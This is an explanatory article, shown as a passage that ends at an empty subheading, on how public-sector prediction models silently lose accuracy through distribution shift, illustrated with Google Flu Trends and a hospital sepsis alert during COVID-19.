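# How government prediction models go out of date unnoticed, and what would reveal it

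## How a government model can fail while appearing to work

Public bodies use statistical and AI models to choose which tax returns to audit, advise judges on whom to hold before trial, classify households as poor or not poor, and estimate the current state of the economy. An administrative model is any statistical or AI model whose output a public body uses to make, rank or inform decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers models ranging from a regression on a few recorded facts to a large language model. It reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools.

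All of these models learn patterns from past data. When society changes, a model keeps returning answers in the same format and to the same number of decimal places, but more and more of them may be wrong. Silent degradation is this loss of accuracy without an error message or other visible failure.

### From old case files to a decision

Suppose a court wants to predict which defendants will miss their next hearing. Analysts collect several years of files on people whom judges released, and turn each file into a row of a table that lists the person's age, charge, earlier arrests, earlier missed hearings, and whether they came back to court. A fitting procedure then finds the weights on the other facts that best reproduce whether each person came back. The analysts test the model on files they left out of the fitting, usually from the same years, and the court installs it if it predicts those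 outcomes well. A clerk then enters each new defendant's details, the software estimates the risk of a missed hearing at, say, 30%, and a judge releases the person, sets conditions or orders detention.

The last column of that table records whether the person came back. This is the ground truth, meaning the actual outcome, measured independently of the model. Analysts need it to build and test the model, but the clerk can get a score without it. A court can therefore run the software for ten years without anyone comparing a single new prediction with what happened.

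Often the court never had the original table either. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy or borrow one that someone else fitted to a different population.

### What can change

Write x for the recorded facts about a person and y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two, meaning how often each combination turns up, splits into two factors:

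P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x)

P(x) is the mix of cases, such as how many defendants are 19 and how many have three earlier arrests. P(y|x) is the link from facts to outcome, such as the share of 19-year-olds with three earlier arrests who miss court. The model estimates P(y|x). Distribution shift, or drift, means any difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it now handles. In the formula, it can be a change in P(x), in P(y|x), or in both.

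If only P(x) changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. For example, a factory closes, and a benefits office that mostly dealt with older claimants now has many young ones, though a young claimant is exactly as likely as before to make a mistake on the form. If P(y|x) changes, they call it concept drift. For example, a court starts texting people reminders of their hearings, and defendants with the same record as last year's now miss fewer of them. Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* describes legislators in all fifty US states altering their pretrial systems within five years, while many jurisdictions were adopting tools that forecast from historical data. Slower social change can also cause concept drift, as when models built on an older Chicago cohort overpredicted arrest for a younger one.

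Concept drift sounds as if people must have started behaving differently, but a fact missing from the file is enough. Let u be something nobody recorded, such as whether the defendant has a stable address. Then, summing over the values of u,

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, u)P(u|x)

If rents rise and fewer defendants of each recorded type have a stable address, P(u|x) changes. P(y|x) then changes too, even though people with an address and people without one behave exactly as they did before. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) suggests that missing variables like this are a reason changes in P(y|x) are so common in tabular data, which is the kind of data governments mostly have.

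A change can be of both kinds at once. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists rising wages as a covariate shift, since more applicants now report high incomes. But if households now struggle on an income that used to be comfortable, the link between income and repayment has changed too.

The base rate, P(y), is how common the outcome is in the whole population. It can change because the mix changed, the link changed, or both. In one special case, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the profile of people who have the outcome and of people who don't, stays the same. In a bad flu season, for example, more patients have flu, but those who have it cough and run fevers just as flu patients did before. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have flu than in the summer, so P(y|x) has changed too, and a model fitted to summer patients will give risks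 that are too low.

### Right order, wrong numbers

Two common measures of a model's predictions, calibration and ranking accuracy, can give very different results. A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Ranking accuracy, measured by the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random person who has the outcome scored higher than a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

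Suppose a model assigns each of 10,000 people to one of two groups. At first, the risk it predicts for each group is exactly right. Then society changes, and the true rate in each group halves.

| Group | People | Predicted risk | Predicted events | Events before the change | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Lower score | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 800 | 400 |
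| Everyone | 10,000 | 16% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |

The model now predicts twice the true number of events, but its AUC has fallen only from 0.68 to 0.66, a drop that an analyst who tracks only the AUC would probably dismiss. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. Before the change, half of the people with the outcome were in the higher group, and 7,200 of the 8,400 without it (86%) were in the lower group. The person with the outcome therefore had the higher score in 0.5 × 0.86 = 43% of pairs. Another 50% of pairs were tied, which adds 0.25 and brings the AUC to 0.68. After the change, 7,600 of the 9,200 people without the outcome (83%) are in the lower group, and the same calculation gives 0.66.

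The error matters more to the 2,000 people in the higher group. If the agency acts on anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it still acts on all of them, although their true risk is 20% and a calibrated model would have put nobody above that threshold. The same 10,000 people have the same recorded facts, so P(x) has not changed, and a check that compares this year's inputs with last year's would find no difference.

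Medicine has the best-documented real examples, because hospitals record deaths whatever the model predicted. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model went from overstating deaths by about a third to predicting 2.7 times as many as occurred, yet its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. Both factors of the formula seem to have contributed. Patients got older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare improved, which reduced deaths.

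A steady AUC can also hide a large difference in who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the first, which was well calibrated, selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

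Rankings can also become less accurate if people's risks don't rise or fall roughly together. If the higher group's true rate in the example had dropped to 10% while the lower group's stayed the same, the AUC would have fallen to 0.5. Not every model drifts, however. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) applied a score frozen in 2015 to four later surveys of US school students. The score's AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, and it overestimated average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023, but not in 2021. The paper also cites a study of about 13.1 million later health visits in which both ranking and calibration held. An agency therefore can't tell from a model's age alone whether it has gone wrong.

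The two failures need different repairs. Recalibration adjusts the predicted levels to new data, while retraining estimates the relationships between inputs and outcomes again. In the flu case, where only the base rate moved, the log-odds of the outcome shift by the same amount for every patient, so adding one constant to the predicted log-odds corrects the model. A model that no longer ranks people correctly needs retraining, which takes more fresh outcomes. Ma and colleagues found that with only 250 new records, refitting the whole score lowered its AUC by about 0.04, and the one-constant correction beat it in all 50 repetitions.

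### Why nobody notices

A program that runs out of memory crashes, but a model that applies outdated weights to today's facts still runs as its engineers designed it to, and every dashboard for uptime and response time stays green. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a rough count, classing 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, including two of the four cases of model drift but none of the four infrastructure failures. These numbers are tiny, and they probably understate the share of failures that are silent, because somebody has to notice a failure before it can enter a collection of incidents.

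An agency can check a model by comparing its predictions with what actually happened (the "ground truth"), but that information comes late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that fraud and credit teams wait weeks to months for it. Governments often wait longer because their models predict outcomes further ahead. If a court's model predicts re-arrest within two years, the first complete evidence about today's defendants arrives in two years, and by then the court has scored two more years of people. At workshops held in 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, participants were still asking how to detect when a model becomes stale. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth among the main barriers.

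Some outcome data never arrives. Courts learn whether a defendant would have come back only if a judge released the defendant, and child welfare agencies learn how some cases turn out only if they opened an investigation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives both as examples of selective labels, which are outcomes available only for cases that received a particular decision. This can completely hide a model's errors from monitoring. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, suppose a court detains the 2,000 with the higher score. Their true risk then falls from 40% to 10%, while the other 8,000 stay at 10%. The court has outcomes only for the 8,000, whose predicted and actual rates match, so its records show no error even though the model predicts four times the true risk for the 2,000 people in jail.

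A tax agency has the reverse problem because it audits only the high scorers. If the evasion rate among the 8,000 low scorers triples from 10% to 30%, there are 1,600 more evaders, and none of them appear in the audit results.

In a feedback loop the model's decisions change the data by which people later judge or retrain it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out a bare version of the mathematics. One officer patrols two areas, A and B, with true crime rates of 10% and 11%. Each day a draw from an urn of coloured balls decides where the officer goes, and each crime the officer finds adds a ball of that area's colour. If A's share of the balls is p, the chance that the next ball is A's is

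0.10p / (0.10p + 0.11(1 − p))

which is smaller than p for any p between 0 and 1. Even if patrols begin at the correct split, with 47.6% of them going to A, only 45% of newly recorded crimes will come from A. The share slides, the next draw favours B a little more, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. The records then appear to confirm that B is where the crime is. Real police forces also get calls from residents, and Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the effect without removing it.

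Decisions based on a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. A hospital that has to cut back on radiotherapy for dying cancer patients might reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor predicted survival, so they would lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They would then die sooner, which fits the prediction, and the model's AUC would go up. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a proof that, for a simple model with one yes-or-no fact and one treatment, a harmful policy can leave the AUC unchanged or higher. An employment service that withheld training from jobseekers with poor predicted prospects could produce the same pattern. Conversely, if an agency uses a good prediction to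 prevent a bad outcome, the prediction will look worse afterwards.

### Drift and bad design

Many government models are poor from the day they go live, for reasons unrelated to later social change. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) refers to an investigation that found a widely discussed tool for predicting reoffending was about 65% accurate overall. That figure alone is not evidence of drift, because a single measurement cannot show a decline. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) also distinguish changes in the population from faults in how a model was built, such as overfitting, where analysts fit too complex a model to too little data and it reproduces accidents of the sample. An overfitted model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low from the first new case onward. Another design fault is choosing the wrong outcome to predict.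 A policing model trained on recorded incidents predicts where police will record incidents, which may not be where crime happens, and newer data of the same kind will not fix this.

If a vendor fitted a borrowed model to another state's defendants, there is distribution shift from the first day of use, before society has had time to change. A faulty data feed can also look like drift, for example if a form starts asking for monthly income but the software still treats the figure as weekly. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) class such faults as unnatural drift, and the remedy is to repair the feed rather than change the model.

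To tell a design flaw from drift or a broken data feed, an agency needs to have measured the model against local ground truth at launch and to measure it the same way later. A low score at both dates points to design, while a good score followed by a bad one points to drift or a broken feed. Without the first measurement, the agency has little evidence for either explanation.

### When the officials leave

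For most of the history of the welfare state, someone handled each case in person. Political scientists, following Michael Lipsky, call caseworkers, police officers and similar officials street-level bureaucrats. *Data Discretion*, by Gordon, Harlow and colleagues, describes how these officials use local context to make decisions that the rules leave open. *Street–Level Algorithms*, by Alkhatib and Bernstein, applies the same idea to software, which has to produce a decision even in situations that neither the policy nor the training data cover.

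Officials who work alongside a model make up for some of its errors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers did additional "repair work" around the algorithms they had to use. Caseworkers also have a view of the family that did not come from the model. If a state removes these officials, it loses both the repairs and the independent view, and the model's own decisions increasingly shape the records that remain.

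Officials have prejudices of their own, and they are bad at measuring rates. If a caseworker handles 40 families a month and the true rate of bad outcomes falls from 10% to 5%, the caseworker will see about two bad outcomes a month instead of about four, which is easy to put down to luck. Caseworkers are more likely to notice a new kind of case, such as a claimant whose circumstances fit no box on the form, or the fifth family in a week with a problem that nobody had last year. The model's data has no column for these circumstances, and once the caseworker is gone, nobody is there to ask for one to be added.

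## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google Flu Trends was a website that used Google searches to estimate how many patients were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. It ran from November 2008 to August 2015 and eventually covered 29 countries. Its intended users included health officials, who decide how much vaccine to stock and where to send it. No official with first-hand knowledge of patients reviewed the estimates before they went online. But in the United States, a government agency kept counting these doctor visits every week, so anyone could check Google's estimates against an independent source.

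### From search terms to doctor visits

Each week, nearly 3,000 health care providers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how many of their outpatients have a fever together with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the share of outpatients with these symptoms one to two weeks later. Google set out to estimate that share with a delay of about a day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe how they chose the queries for Google Flu Trends. They took the 50 million most common US queries from search logs starting in 2003 and calculated each one's share of all searches by week and region. They then tested each query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's flu figures, which covered 128 weeks in nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They ranked the queries by how well they fitted across the regions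 and added up the top 45, the number that best matched data held out of the fitting. The next 55 queries included some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's, and the match with the held-out data dropped steeply after number 81, "oscar nominations". According to some later accounts, the engineers removed the basketball searches by hand, but the published procedure simply cuts the list at 45.

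The final model was one line:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 queries' combined share of all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Fitting the model sets the constants β0 and β1. If β1 were 1, a doubling of flu-related searches would roughly double the estimated share of visits, whatever had made people search. Q adds up the queries without weighting them, so a popular query moves the estimate more than a rare one, even if the rare one tracks flu better.

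The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks that the team had held back for testing. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates, and they wrote that the system was not meant to replace ordinary surveillance.

### The missed pandemic of 2009

The first pandemic in over forty years began a few months later, and Google's estimates were far too low. In late April 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and the official count jumped across much of the country. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal seasonal level from May to August. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits at its peak, while Google's estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

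*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of each epidemic by adding up the percentage points by which the flu share exceeded its normal level each week. It also computed R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in perfect proportion.

| Epidemic in the US | Official excess | Google's excess | Google ÷ official | R² |
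|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009, rebuilt model | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012–13, rebuilt model | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 | 0.90 |

Google's estimates put one epidemic at 3% of its measured size and another at 268%, yet R² was at least 0.90 both times. Like the AUC, correlation doesn't change if every estimate is multiplied by three, so it can't show whether the estimates are the right size. It can also depend heavily on which weeks an analyst includes. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of only 0.29 for nearly the same months of 2009. The evaluation left out two weeks around the start of May because of the media attention. The official figures spiked in those weeks, so leaving them out probably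 explains much of the difference.

The cause was concept drift, a change in the relationship between searches and the official flu count. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia (often misspelled "pnumonia"), made up 48% of the original model's search volume. Cook and colleagues found that people made these searches less than expected from the official count, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking it. They suggest that the virus's complications differed, and that people may use different words for flu in summer than in winter. The official count may have drifted too, since some evidence suggests that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

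Google launched a rebuilt model on 24 September 2009. It kept the basic method but added data from the first months of the pandemic. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old list, and searches about symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8% in the old model. As the table shows, it followed the shape of the autumn wave closely but underestimated its size by about a quarter.

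Google also replaced the old model's past estimates on its website with the new model's. In 2010 the site showed a curve that rose with the pandemic in spring 2009, but it had not shown that curve at the time. An agency that overwrites old predictions loses the evidence of how its model performed when people were relying on it.

### Two years of estimates that were too high

The 2009 model then ran for four years. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, and *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) again described yearly retraining. But *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own review of what had gone wrong, states that the company evaluated the model after each season but, because it had performed well, did not update it annually. The known revision dates (2009, 2013 and 2014) fit the review better.

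*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's estimate was higher than the CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated that 2.86% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC estimated 1.74%. Google's figure was 64% too high, but the gap was only 1.1 percentage points because the flu season was mild, and Google's engineers judged the model by the gap in percentage points. They also considered the timing of the season's start and peak more important than its size. By Olson and colleagues' definition of the start, the model placed it eight weeks early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

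In the week of 13 January 2013, Google's estimate reached 10.56%, while the official figure was 4.52%. Both series were public, so an outsider could see the discrepancy almost at once. By 26 January, Keith Winstein of MIT had charted them and marked a gap of 6.3 points (Winstein, 2013, *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*). *Nature* reported the error in February.

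### Overfitting, Google's own changes, or panic

Lazer and colleagues had published two explanations in March 2014. The first was overfitting. With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries will match the flu curve by chance. The data points also came from only four flu seasons, all in winter, so any search that rises every winter would have fitted fairly well. Cook and colleagues had evidence against overfitting, because the fit was about as good when they held out one season and predicted it from the others. But the held-out season was another winter, so a model that had partly learned to detect winter would pass this test and still fail as the original model did in the spring of 2009.

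An overfitted model makes errors from the first new cases. The rebuilt model tracked the official count reasonably well in 2009–10 and its estimates drifted upwards later, so overfitting is a weaker explanation for the errors after 2011.

The second explanation was that Google had changed the search engine that supplied the data. In June 2011 the company reported that it now suggested additional search terms, so someone who typed a general query about flu might be offered one about treatments. In February 2012 it reported that a search for "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how a cold differs from flu. Each change can increase flu-related searches even if the number of flu cases stays the same. The model divided flu-related searches by total searches, which corrects for growth in Google's use but not for a shift towards particular queries.

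Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between a cold and flu, rose and fell with the model's errors. The June 2011 change also came shortly before the long run of high estimates. This evidence is circumstantial, and stronger evidence is hardly possible because Google never published the list of queries. Google had a reason to withhold it, since searches for one of the model's queries rose immediately after *The New York Times* printed it in 2008. But without the list, only Google could trace an error to a particular product change, and the engineers improving the search engine had no reason to think about flu estimates.

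Google preferred a third explanation, that news coverage had frightened healthy people into searching. Copeland and colleagues explain that the system already had a detector for sudden spikes, but it looked for the three-to-seven-day spikes that news stories usually cause, so it missed searches that stayed high for a whole season.

Google blamed heavy news coverage for the errors, but the 64% error came in January 2012, a year before that coverage. Lazer and colleagues objected that the 2009 model had come through the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu of 2009 without such errors. This is weaker evidence against Google's explanation, because Google had built that model on data from 2003 to 2008 and from the spring and summer of 2009, so the selection would have favoured queries that those two panics had not disturbed. Only the autumn of 2009 was a real test, and the estimates then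 were too low.

In its review, Google compared several models' estimates for the week of 13 January 2013, when the true figure was 4.52%. The model in use gave 10.56%. The same model retrained on data up to 2012 gave 8.21%, which removes about two fifths of the error. Elastic net, a method that gives each query its own weight, gave 5.82%. The engineers chose these methods after seeing the season, so the last figure overstates how accurate they would have been at the time. Even so, a large part of the overshoot seems to have come from old weights and the crude sum of queries, and a smaller part from something new that winter. Other teams' models of search data also missed that peak, which suggests that the surge in searches was real. Panic could therefore explain the worst weeks, but it is unlikely to explain the two-year run of errors.

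### Errors that repeat

In a March 2014 analysis, Lazer and colleagues compared the mean absolute errors of weekly flu estimates, measured in percentage points of doctor visits. Google's error was 0.486. A projection from CDC figures at least two weeks old, adjusted for the time of year, had an error of 0.311. A model that combined Google's estimates, the old CDC figures and Google's own recent errors had an error of 0.232. Google's data therefore contained information that the CDC's lacked, but the website's users would have had more accurate estimates from a projection based on the old CDC figures alone.

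The combined model did well partly because Google's errors were predictable. Let e(t) be Google's estimate minus the official figure in week t. If a model has used all the available information, e(t − 2) says nothing about e(t). Google's errors were autocorrelated, meaning that a high estimate a fortnight ago made a high estimate this week more likely. Suppose that, on average,

e(t) = 0.8 × e(t − 2)

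If Google's estimate was 1 point too high two weeks ago, today's is probably about 0.8 points too high, and anyone can use public numbers to work this out and subtract 0.8. Google could have made the same correction.

The problem could have been detected without knowing its cause. The estimates were too high in at least 100 of the 108 weeks, so they must have been too high in at least 44 of the first 52. If a sound model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate, and each week is independent, the chance of that many overestimates is about 1 in 5 million. Even a good model's errors aren't fully independent, so the true chance is larger, but the signal was already very strong by August 2012, five months before the worst week.

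Google changed the model in the autumn of 2013 to reduce the effect of media spikes and to use elastic net regression. The new version's estimates were about 12% lower in the weeks where Lazer and colleagues could compare the two. They were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak was 30% above the CDC's. Errors also still repeated from week to week in nine of ten regions.

### Repeating last week's number

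In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicted that each week's share of flu-related visits would equal the latest share published by the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so testing with final numbers gives the rule an unfair advantage. With the numbers available at the time, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google.

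*Transparent modelling of influenza incidence* credits the rule's success to its simplicity. In a commentary on the paper, Castle replies that it conflates simplicity with adaptability, and the evidence favours Castle. Google's original model was also simple, with one input and two constants, but the constants stayed fixed while the world changed. A complicated model that keeps adapting can also beat the rule. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that is refitted every week to the previous two years of searches and official figures. It drops queries that have stopped being useful and keeps 14 out of 100 on average. The table gives each model's mean absolute error divided by the error of repeating last week's official figure, so a number above 1 means the model did worse than repeating that figure.

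| Period | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Google's 0.78 for 2009 probably includes estimates that the rebuilt model made after the fact, so the next three rows are the useful ones. The model was already worse than the simple rule of reusing last week's number in 2010–11, and more than three times worse in 2011–12, when its error in percentage points still looked harmless. Comparing the two at the end of each season would have exposed the problem at least a year before *Nature* did.

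ARGO's estimate was too low in the first week of the 2009 pandemic because data from past seasons pulled it towards the level normal for the time of year. Giving more weight to searches corrected the error a week later. ARGO also missed the 2012–13 peak. The simple rule is always a week behind, so it can never give early warning of a sudden rise, and early warning was the original reason for using searches.

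### What searches are still good for

The best defence of Flu Trends is that critics tested it as a replacement for the official count, when Google had offered it as a supplement. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) fed three weeks of Google's estimates and of the CDC's first-published figures into a correction model. Excluding 2012–13, the model cut Google's mean squared error by 44%, to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for an estimate from official data alone. In 2012–13 it cut Google's error by 89%, which would have prevented the embarrassment, but the remaining error (0.617) was still higher than that from official data alone (0.431). Search data therefore improved the estimates in normal seasons but made them worse in the abnormal one, when officials most needed accurate figures.

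*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model based on past flu levels reduced the model's error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history it used. For the 2014–15 season, Google launched a model that also took in the CDC's figures as they appeared, but Kandula and Shaman did not find it a marked improvement.

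In August 2015 Google stopped publishing estimates and began sending its search data to the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*). Researchers elsewhere also came to treat searches as one source among several. *Flu Detector* (Lampos, 2016) presented a service for England as a possible complement to the official scheme. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based estimates had no large errors in the severe flu seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

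*Compressing Search with Language Models* (Mulc and Steele, 2024) returns to estimating US flu rates from searches alone. It uses a language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "pnumonia" and "pneumonia" end up close together. It then averages these lists over millions of searches and trains a neural network to estimate flu rates from the result. The estimates are at least as accurate as those of models that also use past flu figures. Dependence on a short list of exact phrases was a weakness of the 2008 model, and this method avoids it. However, it still assumes that people who search in a certain way are as likely to be ill as they were in the training data, and a new suggestion feature or a frightening news story could make that assumption false again.

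### The official count

Google's estimates did not affect how the CDC counted doctor visits, so the CDC's data could reveal Google's errors. If the government had closed its reporting network in 2010 to save money, Google's estimate of 10.56% would have been the only figure for mid-January 2013. It would have been believable because that season was early and moderately severe. Corrected models such as ARGO would not have helped, because they need a new official figure every week.

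The count is also imperfect, since it depends on who decides to see a doctor, and it records symptoms without confirming flu. But its faults had different causes from Google's, so comparing the two was enough to expose an error of 100%. Google could build its models only for countries that already had official figures to fit them to. Stefansen still suggested in 2014 that such models could be "incredibly helpful" for countries with no official flu tracking. In those countries, an estimate could be twice the true level for years, and nobody would have a second number to compare it with.

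## Hospital sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19

A hospital that uses a model to warn of sepsis has no independent count like the CDC's to check the model against, because nurses and doctors act on the warnings, and their treatment changes who becomes seriously ill. In April 2020, the hospital of the University of Michigan, a public university, switched off its sepsis alert after nurses reported too many alerts. The published evidence doesn't show whether the model had also become less accurate.

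### What the alert predicted

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Michigan's alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders, and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such models, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's alert went off at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

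The drug orders used in the score included antibiotics, a design flaw unrelated to the pandemic. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so part of the score repeated what staff already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

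Many patients with COVID-19 had a fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, and the sickest had failing organs. Bacterial sepsis causes the same signs, and the model had learned from patients who fell ill before the new virus existed. The cause of a fever is the unrecorded fact u in the formula for P(y|x). In April 2020 a virus caused far more fevers than usual, so a fever was less likely to mean bacterial sepsis, even though bacterial sepsis still caused the same signs.

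COVID-19 can also cause sepsis directly. In a study of five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022, reported by McKnight's Senior Living, 5.4% of stays involved the virus and 1.5% involved sepsis associated with it. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 stays therefore involved sepsis, so a sepsis alert for a patient with COVID-19 could have been correct.

### More alerts from fewer patients

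In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives combined daily figures for all 24 hospitals.

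| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room, and patients who come in for those are usually less ill. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. Cancelled operations can therefore explain less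 than half of the rise to 21%, and none of the 410 extra alerts a day. The extra alerts came from patients who really were at higher risk, or from patients whose risk the model overstated.

The share of patients with an alert changed before the number of alerts did. It stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case and reached 10.6% a week after it, when the number of alerts was still normal. This early rise came from a fall in the number of patients, so a hospital needs to track both the share and the number of alerts to tell emptier wards from a real surge in alerts.

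### How Michigan came to switch it off

Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. According to Singh, nurses there had reported that the number of alerts "felt untenable". In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write that the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI then took the model out of use. They attribute the decision to "spurious alerting" caused by changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and say the pandemic had also altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. They therefore describe both covariate shift and concept drift, but give no measurements of either.

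The letter calls the decision "decommission", but Michigan later used the model again. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using the original version for live alerts before it changed to a successor in November 2024.

The nurses' warning reached a committee that had the power to act on it. The hospital's computers recorded every alert, but neither paper reports that an automatic monitor raised the alarm, and the count of alerts at the 24 hospitals appeared only in November 2021, about 19 months after the pause. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report doubts about a model and tell them what came of their reports. They also want committees to monitor inputs, outputs and accuracy, and their checklist of things that can go wrong includes Google's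 failure to capture the swine flu epidemic.

Staff reports are better at revealing too many alerts than too few. Nurses noticed the alerts because each one took up their time. If the scores had drifted downwards instead, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and probably would not have reported the missing ones.

### Too many alerts or wrong alerts

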